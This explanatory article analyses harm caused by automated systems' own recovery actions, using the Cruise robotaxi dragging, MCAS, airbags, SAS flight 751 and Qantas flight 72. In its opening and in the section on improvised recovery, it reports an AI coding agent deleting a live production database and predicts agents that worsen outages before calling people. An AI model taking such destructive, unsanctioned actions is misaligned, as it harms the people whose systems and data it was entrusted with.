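# When an automated system's response to its own failure causes further harm

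## What counts as secondary harm from a recovery action

Secondary harm from a recovery action is the additional harm an automated system causes by responding to a failure. In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet as it began to pull over, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). In February 2026, an AI coding agent deleted an online course platform's live database while clearing away duplicate cloud resources, according to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* by the platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev.

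The initial failure is the first fault, collision or mistaken action, whoever or whatever caused it. A recovery action is anything a system does automatically because it has detected an initial failure, or because its sensors or software have wrongly indicated one. Examples include pulling over, restarting, retrying and undoing an earlier action. Secondary harm is harm that would not have occurred if the system had not taken the recovery action, or had taken a specified alternative instead.

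Designers usually intend a recovery action to bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which they judge it can acceptably remain after a failure. For a car, this is often a stop at the roadside. How safe such a state is depends on the surroundings, and the names can mislead. Koopman points out that the "minimal risk condition", the standard name for the stopped state an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot or should not continue, is only a stable stop, with no guarantee that the risk is minimal.

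### Harm compared with what?

The secondary harm from a recovery action, relative to some alternative, is H(r) − H(a), where H(r) is the harm that follows the action and H(a) is the harm that would have followed the alternative. A positive result means the action did more harm than the alternative would have, and a negative result means it did less. The usual alternatives are doing nothing, stopping and staying put, and asking a person. For the San Francisco taxi, Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car could have asked a person, by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved again.

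The idea comes from moral philosophy. On the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna considers attractive in *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson turned this into a statistical measure, but they compare with a chosen default rather than with inaction, as the philosophers' wording suggests. The natural default is a placebo for a drug and standard clinical practice for a doctor accused of negligence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines an AI agent's expected harm relative to a baseline decision.

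Whether a recovery action counts as causing secondary harm can depend on the alternative it is compared with, as an example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows. A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have led to a collision that injured him much more severely, but Bob argues that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. Beckers and colleagues value the outcomes for Bob at 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision, which correspond to harms of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the stationary car is treated as the initial failure and steering into the fence as the recovery action, the action reduces harm by 0.5 compared with doing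 nothing but, if Bob is right, adds 0.5 compared with alerting him.

| Alternative | Harm with the fence | Harm under the alternative | Secondary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Alert Bob | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The arithmetic in both rows is correct, but the manufacturer considers only the two options it gave the car, while Bob counts a third, alerting him. His row also assumes that he is right about his driving. If, once alerted, he would avoid the obstacle with probability p and otherwise hit it, then alerting him has an expected harm of 1 − p, and the fence is the worse choice only if p is above one half. A manufacturer that designs for a 10-second reaction time in effect assumes that p is close to zero.

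The choice of alternative needs limits, because someone can always imagine a better response after the event, and every imperfect recovery would then count as harmful. A reasonable rule is that the alternative must be something the system could have done at the time, using information it had or could have obtained, and that whoever gives the verdict must name it. Beckers and colleagues also require a harmful outcome to fall below a default level of well-being, though they accept that reasonable people will disagree about where that level lies.

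One objection to the comparison is that it gives zero when a recovery action injures someone whom the initial failure was about to injure just as badly, even though the machine plainly did the injuring. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees would have died either way, yet the drone seems to have harmed them. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the bombing as harm by holding fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked. That seems right for questions of blame, but the zero is still informative for design, because withholding the recovery action would have saved nobody.

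In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh raises the broader objection that in most ordinary cases there is no fact about whether the victim would otherwise have been better off. A partial reply is to compare chances. An engineer can simulate a crash many times with the pull-over disabled and report how often the pedestrian fares better, without claiming to know what would have happened in the actual crash. On this reading, secondary harm is an estimate, which is much firmer for some alternatives, such as the car staying still, than for others, such as a startled driver swerving.

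### What the term leaves out

In a cascading failure, one fault causes the next, whether or not any system responds. For example, a burst pipe floods an electrical room, and the loss of power stops the pumps that would have drained it. *Beyond Normal Accidents* reviews the theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who observed that small events in tightly coupled systems escalate before operators can understand them. Such an escalation may include a recovery action, but if it doesn't, it falls outside the definition, however severe the damage.

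Harm from a person's mistaken response does not count as secondary harm either, although it often arises in a similar way. Surfing Complexity's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), a post on a software reliability blog, proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix something minor or unexpected behaviour in a subsystem whose purpose is reliability. Amazon's cloud outages include both kinds. Its storage service S3 failed in February 2017 after staff intervened manually to debug a slow billing system. Its database service DynamoDB failed in September 2015 when healthy storage servers took themselves out of service, following a protocol that was presumably there for fault tolerance. Only the DynamoDB outage could count as secondary harm here. The conjecture is based on a reading of incident reports, with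 three examples, so it gives no rate for either kind.

A recovery that simply fails to help does not cause secondary harm. At a Google Cloud data centre, engineers had disconnected one of two power feeds for maintenance when a cable fault cut the other. Batteries took over and should have been needed for only a few minutes, until the emergency generators started. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage* explains that the sensors showed good voltage and the generators stayed off. Customers were worse off than if the generators had run, but no worse off than if the building had never had any. The recovery system took no action that could have been withheld, so there was no secondary harm. Beckers and colleagues draw a similar line with a man who thinks of giving a friend some golf clubs and then keeps them. The friend has missed a benefit, but he has not been harmed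 unless he had some reason to expect the clubs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes test another part of the definition, the requirement that the harmful action be a recovery action. The aircraft's engines are larger than those of its predecessor and sit higher and further forward. In some unusual conditions, such as the approach to a stall, their size and position made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the wing meets the air at a high angle, known as the angle of attack. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the purpose of MCAS was to give pilots the required feel in the column. Boeing describes the aim as an aircraft that "feels and flies like other 737s".

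On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and it pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered with the trim switches on their control wheels. Releasing the switches reset MCAS, and about five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes this sequence and reports that later in the flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false reading 59 degrees higher than the other sensor's activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

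The comparison with doing nothing is unusually clear in this case because something close to that alternative happened on the Lion Air aircraft's preceding flight. With the same sensor disagreement, a different crew switched off the electric stabiliser trim, flew on by hand and landed.

The MCAS crashes lack a detected failure, because nothing in the software identified the sensor as faulty. MCAS treated a false reading as true and responded as designed, which makes the crashes look more like a cascade, in which bad data passed through a normal function to the tail. However, an international panel of aviation authorities wrote in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it could not completely rule out that MCAS worked as a stall protection system. If it did, an approaching stall would be the initial failure, and the nose-down push would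 be a recovery from a failure that had not happened. Boeing has denied that MCAS was meant to prevent stalls, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

The stated purpose seems the better guide, and by that standard MCAS falls just outside the definition. Otherwise almost any controller that corrects a deviation, even a household thermostat, would be performing a recovery action. The case is still useful because a scripted response to a real fault can go wrong in the same way, by acting on a false reading and then acting again. Boeing's redesign addressed both problems. The new software ignores the sensors when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, allows one activation per event, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* describes a similar case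 in software, in which a system for shielding customers from malicious bots ended up hurting those customers. Like MCAS, that system had a protective function but was not recovering from an earlier failure.

### Airbags, which kill some people and save many more

An airbag is a recovery action by any definition, since it inflates in a fraction of a second when sensors detect a collision, but it can also kill people. In *Special Crash Investigations*, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributed more than 290 deaths since 1990 to frontal airbags inflating in crashes of minor to moderate severity. About 68 percent of the dead were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers were children and infants, most of them unbelted or in rear-facing seats that put their heads close to the bag. But Mueller, in *Airbags*, cites an estimate that frontal airbags saved 70,059 lives through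 2019.

Adding harms and benefits into one total hides secondary harm, such as the death of a child who would probably have survived a minor crash if the airbag had not deployed. Richens and colleagues count harm and benefit separately. In their example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way 80 percent survive, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10 percent of all patients, would have lived without it, while the first treatment kills no one. Recovery actions can be assessed the same way, so an airbag can do secondary harm to one person and still be well worth fitting.

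The total also depends on which people it counts. By November 1996, NHTSA had credited airbags with saving 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers, and had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child. That is roughly one child killed for every five passengers saved, compared with one for every 54 people saved when drivers are included.

Early airbags did very well compared with no airbag, but they did avoidable harm compared with a gentler design. Carmakers reduced the inflation force from the 1998 models onward, and later rules brought in sensors that change how the bag deploys for a small occupant or a child seat. Safety campaigns meanwhile persuaded parents to move children to the back. NHTSA confirmed two airbag deaths in 2007 and one in 2008, though the figures do not show how much each measure contributed. Designers can choose a gentler airbag, but a car in the middle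 of a crash has only the one already installed. Judging the design therefore means considering more alternatives than judging the machine's behaviour in the moment.

### Scripted and improvised recovery

Airbag inflation and the taxi's pull-over were scripted recoveries, in which the system responds to a detected condition by following a rule that designers set in advance. The deletion of the course database was an improvised recovery, which an AI agent works out at the time, with no rule written for that case. An AI agent here means a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing records.

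Improvisation is attractive because scripts can't cover every fault. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) cites Ashby's Law, a principle from control theory that a controller must be more complex the more system states it has to handle. An AI agent is, in principle, complex enough to handle unforeseen faults. The post discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, a company founder, to have AI agents respond first to software outages and call a person only when they are stuck. It expects this to work in many cases, but it also predicts an incident in which the agents keep trying, make matters worse, and only then bring in people, who have to untangle the original fault and the attempted repairs together.

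Whether recovery is scripted or improvised affects what a developer can show before putting a system into use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For scripted recovery, the developer can assess each rule in turn and argue that its response is better than doing nothing, stopping or asking a person, including when the sensors are wrong. Improvised recovery has no such list of rules, so the safety case has to rely more on other safeguards, such as limits on what the agent has permission to delete.

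## A robotaxi that misread its own collision

Before software can apply a scripted recovery, it has to establish what went wrong, often using sensors that the failure has damaged or obstructed. If it gets this wrong, a rule that suits one kind of failure can do harm in another. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian with its front bumper, then followed its rule for a side impact and dragged her.

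The robotaxi's operator, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator after redacting parts of Exponent's analysis. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the car misdiagnosed the collision while working as designed.

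### The collision

At about 9:29 pm the empty taxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane at Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated, and a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

The taxi's software had been tracking her for about 30 seconds. It predicted she would be out of the way in time, and the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's traffic code, which tells drivers to reduce speed as they approach someone in a crosswalk. She cleared the taxi's lane, but oncoming traffic then held her up in front of the Nissan. The paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either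 path would conflict with the taxi's own route and made no allowance for that collision.

The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her for about 1.7 seconds and threw her into the taxi's lane. The times in the table, from Exponent and Koopman, are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
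| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, and detects her only intermittently from then on |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software correctly identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
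| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The taxi's software had lost track of the pedestrian but detected an unidentified object in the road ahead, and it braked because it treated any such object as a possible person. The taxi began braking half a second after she landed in the lane and slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact. According to Exponent, it could have avoided her only by braking as soon as she landed.

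Exponent also doubted that a human driver would have avoided her. Its analysts took a reaction time of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking, and compared the total with the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. That comparison slightly understates the driver's chances, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. By Exponent's own figures, braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been enough. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2.0 seconds would have braked about a tenth of a second before that deadline, although anyone much slower would still have hit her. Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) reported Koopman's broader objection, made within days of the crash, that a reasonable driver who sees something very bad happen on the road slows down as a precaution.

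The disagreement is about the initial failure. The taxi had already stopped when it began its recovery action, 1.83 seconds after the impact, and neither the Nissan's driver nor the pedestrian had any part in choosing that action.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise's collision detection system registered when the car had hit something and selected what the car would do next. To select a response, it estimated the collision's severity from the type of object and the side of the car it struck. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a notice to the US road safety regulator, explains that the car would pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others. A frontal impact with the pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact counted as less severe and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moved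 to the lane at the edge of the road before halting.

The reasoning was probably that a person struck by the side of a car falls next to it, while a person struck by the front may end up underneath. Exponent's published analysis gives only the manoeuvre's general purpose, which was to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. The rule seems weak even when the car classifies the collision correctly, because someone lying beside the car may have an arm or leg in the path of its wheels.

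The software inferred the location of the impact from its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. That record depended on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a car's own body blocks such sensors' view of the ground beneath and close to it. The pedestrian had landed face down, and Exponent found that just before the impact the lidar could detect only one of her legs, which was bent up and out towards the Nissan's lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it.

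Better pedestrian recognition would not have been enough to prevent the error. The collision system sorted objects into two groups, vehicles and everything else, and handled everything else as if it were a person. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent identification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the pull-over. The software was in effect already treating the collision as one that might involve a person, and it moved the car anyway because it had the wrong position for her.

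The robotaxi also rated the collision as minor. Luu, a blogger who transcribed parts of Quinn Emanuel's report, includes an explanation that Cruise's director of systems integrity prepared the next morning: "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover." In its own text, Quinn Emanuel attributes the "minor" label to Cruise's remote staff. But the staff connected only after the taxi had begun to pull over, so the rating that triggered the pullover must have come from the software.

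A second error had to occur before the taxi could move. The taxi had first stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software calculated that the taxi still had some way to go. With an accurate map, the taxi would probably have stayed put despite the false side impact. Koopman argues that a safe response has to tolerate map errors, because maps will always contain some.

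### The evidence of a trapped person

Some evidence was available before the taxi moved off. Its software had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away. It then lost track of her and registered a collision with an unidentified object. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the moment of impact until the taxi finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the taxi, but it never identified or tracked them.

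The camera images weaken the possible defence that only a sensor under the car could have revealed her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that nobody had trained the software on pictures of legs sticking out from under a vehicle. That would explain why the software failed to recognise her legs, but not why it treated her disappearance as if she had left the scene.

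More evidence arrived during the pull-over. At 3.8 seconds, her body was resisting the car's motion enough to activate traction control, which limits wheelspin. The left rear wheel also began turning at a different speed from the others, and at 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the taxi into what Cruise called a degraded state, in which the software treats part of the car as having failed. The software had flagged a faulty wheel-speed sensor, according to Luu's notes, but the sensor was working and the wheel was turning against the pedestrian's leg.

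This second wrong diagnosis ended the dragging. Without it, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet, five times the distance the taxi covered. Exponent describes the response to the fault as an immediate stop, but the taxi took another three seconds to stop. Koopman points out that this fits a milder response in Cruise's documents, a gradual slowing to a stop. Much harder braking would have been justified if the car had correctly detected a person underneath it.

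The two collisions and the front wheel running over her happened before the taxi first stopped, so the secondary harm came only from the seven seconds of dragging that followed. A contractor who photographed the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from the taxi's final position, and a trail of blood along its path. Koopman has no doubt that the movement made her injuries much worse. In its recall notice, Cruise said only that such a response could increase the risk of injury.

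### Should the car have waited for a person?

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could advise a car when its software requested help, but they did not drive it or watch it continuously. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, the taxi requested help after the collision, but its software let it move without waiting for an answer. The taxi was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, after the dragging had started.

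It is less certain what the operators witnessed. In notes from an internal Cruise review, one recalled that they saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one operator declined an interview and the other did not reply. According to a message from Cruise's chief operating officer, which Luu reproduces, the car moved the full one to two car lengths before it connected to the operators. In either version, nobody had a chance to stop the taxi before it set off.

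Koopman wants the car to wait because scenes after a collision vary too much for a standard manoeuvre to be safe, and the equipment that interprets them may be obstructed or damaged. In this case a person was available within seconds, so the delay would have been short. At a minimum, Koopman says, the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous before the car moves, including anyone who may be under it.

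Cruise had reasons to keep its cars moving. NHTSA (2022) had opened an inquiry into Cruise cars that became immobilised in traffic lanes, where they could strand passengers and cause other drivers to swerve. According to CBS News, San Francisco's transport agencies had reported these incidents. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that such complaints may have led Cruise to programme an immediate pull-over, but this is conjecture.

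Koopman's condition could also be impractical if applied strictly. Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so a car that clipped a traffic cone would have had to stay in its lane until someone confirmed that it had hit a cone. How long a car can safely wait there depends on the road.

A remote operator might also have misunderstood the scene. A Cruise vice-president who played the full video to a city official the next morning, over a poor connection, later told Quinn Emanuel that she had not noticed the dragging. But to keep the car still, an operator would only have needed to know that the taxi had hit someone and that nobody could yet confirm where she was. When rescuers reached the taxi, they asked the remote staff to keep it in place, but it had already moved.

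The response to a more recent collision followed the order of events that Koopman recommends. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road between stopped vehicles. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries and had walked to the side of the road, which made the scene much easier to interpret than the one in San Francisco. Still, the case shows that a robotaxi company can run its service with a person involved before the car moves again.

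### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Cruise's staff thought no designer could reasonably have planned for the crash. The chief executive called it an "edge case". At a meeting with the company, California officials asked about anticipating collisions between other road users. Afterward, Cruise's deputy general counsel agreed with a colleague that the questions were an "insane hypothetical", according to the messages in Luu's notes.

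These remarks are about how the pedestrian came to be in front of the taxi, and on that point they are somewhat persuasive. Few engineers would write a test in which a woman crosses one lane, stops in the next, goes over the roof of a car and lands back in the first. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* disputes even this, since cars do throw pedestrians into other lanes and a designer can plan for that without predicting the exact path.

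The decision to drive on is much harder to excuse as unforeseeable. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but it found that the pull-over fell short of the same human standard. An alert and attentive driver, it wrote, would have known that there had been some kind of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Feeling the bump would have given such a driver enough reason to get out and look, even without having seen the Nissan or known that the object was a person.

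Cruise employees seem to have found it obvious, once they considered it, that a car should not move with a pedestrian underneath. At a meeting with federal officials the next day, someone said that moving that way was the last thing you would want to do. Attendees disagree about whether a Cruise employee or an official said it first, but they recall that the other side agreed.

The argument that such failures are rare is also weaker than it sounds. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the company's collision detection system could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash, so the estimate implies between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance. At the upper end, one such collision would not be very surprising. Fatal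 crashes are so rare that safety researchers commonly count them per 100 million miles, so a single defect with a rate in this range would matter in a large fleet.

A related hazard appeared at another company 19 months later, after the Cruise crash had made this kind of failure widely known. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi then began to move but stopped without touching the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect in which the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the vehicle when it was stationary or nearly so, and then resume the journey. Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, and the rider had only minor injuries. But the weakness resembles Cruise's,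 because the software lost track of a person on the ground at close range and no longer treated that person as a reason to stay still.

### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The affected versions dated back to October 2021. Cruise described the fault narrowly, saying that after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path, the software might make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The company reported that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October.

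Cruise did not specify how the update achieved this. Because the same subsystem detected collisions and selected the response, the engineers could have made it better at locating an impact, or less likely to move the car when the location was in doubt. The second change would protect against a wider range of mistakes because it does not depend on the detector being right, and even an improved detector can misjudge a collision that its designers did not test. The recall notice also does not mention the map error or any requirement to wait for remote staff.

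California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The state said it did so partly because Cruise staff had failed to disclose the dragging when they met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to service.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the end of the federal investigation. The agency examined 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Five involved a collision with a pedestrian, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating and had no automated cars left on public roads.

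## Aircraft systems whose fault responses assumed the wrong situation

Engineers write a recovery rule with a particular failure in mind. They choose a reading they expect that failure to produce and a response that suits it, but the software contains only the reading and the response. The rule therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the reading means that failure has occurred. If a different failure produces the same reading, the system responds in the same way and can cause harm while working as designed.

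Cruise's software incorrectly located the pedestrian at the side of the car. A hidden design assumption can cause harm even when the readings are accurate. Aviation accident reports are a good source of examples, because investigators can compare flight recordings with design documents and often establish what the designers expected.

### More power for a surging engine

On 27 December 1991, Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight 751, a McDonnell Douglas MD-81 with 129 people on board, took off from Stockholm for Copenhagen. The aircraft had stood outdoors overnight with very cold fuel in its wing tanks, and clear ice had formed on top of the wings. Ground staff de-iced the aircraft but missed this layer. As the aircraft lifted off, the ice broke away and went into both engines, which sit behind the wings.

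The ice bent the engines' fan blades, and the right engine started to surge 25 seconds after the captain began to raise the nose. In a surge, the airflow through an engine's compressor repeatedly breaks down, causing bangs and jolts. Reducing power normally stops the surging, while adding power makes it stronger.

The MD-81 had a function, later named Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR), that added power automatically. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, the function existed because many airlines reduced thrust sharply soon after takeoff to limit noise, sometimes so far that the aircraft would have sunk if one engine had then failed and the other had stayed at the reduced setting. ATR armed itself above 350 feet and activated when the two engines differed by at least 0.25 in pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, and by at least 7 percent in fan speed. It then moved both thrust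 levers forward, because the automatic throttle could only move them together.

The first surge easily met these conditions. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) gives the differences as 0.286 in pressure ratio and 19.4 percentage points in fan speed. ATR activated within a second, and the levers began to advance about ten seconds after the first surge. The first officer suggested that the engine had a compressor stall, and the captain pulled its lever back slightly, to 68 percent of its travel. Twenty seconds later, that lever was at 84 percent and the left lever was at 89 percent. The left engine had begun to surge too.

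The right engine broke up 76 seconds after the captain began to raise the nose, and the left engine broke up two seconds later. A second automatic function, which increased the fuel flow to both engines when one lost speed, may have hastened the engine failures. It probably activated as the right engine failed, while the left was already surging. The crew glided down through cloud to a field, where the aircraft hit trees and broke into three pieces. Everyone survived, but eight people were seriously injured.

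The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation also found that the ice damage was limited, and that the left engine would probably not have surged if it had stayed at its original thrust. The right engine could probably have recovered if its power had been reduced enough. The aircraft could then have returned to the airport. On that estimate, most of the damage and injury was secondary harm, because without ATR the crew would probably have had at least one working engine.

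ATR was designed on the unstated assumption that a large difference in thrust meant one engine had stopped and the other was healthy. Moving both levers seemed safe in that situation, because more fuel would help the healthy engine and not make the failed one dangerous. But a surging engine is still running and responds to its lever. The assumption also left out causes that could damage both engines at once, such as ice from both wings.

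The knowledge needed to question this was available. Reducing power was already the normal remedy for a surge. In 1985, two years after the FAA certified ATR, clear ice seriously damaged an engine on a DC-9-51, an earlier aircraft in the same family, and the manufacturer later sent airlines numerous bulletins about the danger. But nobody seems to have connected the ice warnings with ATR. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation, the accident first drew attention to the possibility that a surge could activate ATR.

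SAS could at least have known that ATR existed. The manufacturer fitted it as standard, even for airlines such as SAS that did not make the noise-reducing cutback. The approved flight manual described it under a heading about that cutback procedure, which may explain why nobody at SAS had noticed it. ATR had no warning light of its own. Its only signs were a mode change on a small display, a change in which buttons were lit, and the movement of the levers.

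The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the crew more of the blame. In a letter printed with the Swedish report, its investigator Thomas Haueter argued that the pilots had recognised the surge, that the correct response was well known, and that they had contributed to the damage by not reducing power enough. He also criticised them for not using the emergency checklist. His criticism is fair for the right engine, but the pilots are harder to blame for the left, because they never noticed it surging and it would probably not have surged without ATR.

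In 1992 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. If an engine surged during takeoff, pilots were to disconnect the automatic throttle, reduce thrust on the affected engine, and shut it down if the surging continued. This left automatic thrust restoration (ATR) in place and relied on the crew to stop it from acting, which works only if they recognise the surge in time. The Swedish investigators went further and recommended a way to switch ATR off for airlines that did not need it.

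### A filter that accepted the second spike

ATR responded wrongly to accurate engine readings, whereas on Qantas flight 72 the reading was false, and the aircraft had a filter designed for that problem. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth, with 315 people on board, when it abruptly pitched nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes the pitch-down to the flight control computers, which were responding to a stall that was not happening.

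The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Twelve people were seriously hurt, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

The aircraft had three units that supplied the computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other flight data. Two minutes before the pitch-down, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit was sometimes attaching one measurement's label to another measurement's value, but could not determine why.

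Airbus expected occasional bad readings and had designed the computers to filter them out. For angle of attack, the process had four steps:

1. The computers compared the three units' readings 25 times a second. If one reading differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, they used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this figure could change.
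3. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the middle value, even for a moment, they kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with unit 3 or limiting the change. They then returned to step 2.

The flaw was in the fourth step, where the computers accepted a second spike if one was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. Airbus's simulations reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, with the following sequence.

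| Seconds from the first spike | Reading from unit 1 | Figure used by the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 | First spike | 2.3°, held in memory |
| Before 1.0 | Spike ends | 2.3°, held in memory |
| 1.2 | Second spike, 50.6° | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 | Second spike continues | About 26° |
| After about 1.6 | Spike ends | Falls gradually towards the true value |

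At 26°, the wing would have been close to or beyond a stall, so two protective functions pushed the nose down, one contributing 4° of elevator movement and the other 6°. The limit on how quickly the figure could change then made matters worse by slowing its return to the true value. Airbus had included this limit to stop a sudden false value from having much effect, but the false value had bypassed it in step 4. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

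False data led the protective functions to pitch the aircraft down to recover from a stall that was not happening, much as MCAS responded to a false angle of attack. The aircraft was in steady flight in smooth air. Nobody would have been hurt if these functions had done nothing, so all the injuries count as secondary harm.

Airbus had a sensible reason for the unguarded step. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely rely on an old angle of attack while manoeuvring, so it required the computers to take a fresh reading before they could start another hold. The hidden assumption was that by then the bad reading would have ended or the computers would have excluded the unit. That held for a single short spike, which would have ended, and for a lasting error, which would have failed the one-second test in step 1. But when two short spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, the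 bad reading was back in time for the fresh reading, and neither spike lasted long enough to fail the test. A worse fault, in which unit 1 sent a steady false value, would have been safer because the computers would have rejected it.

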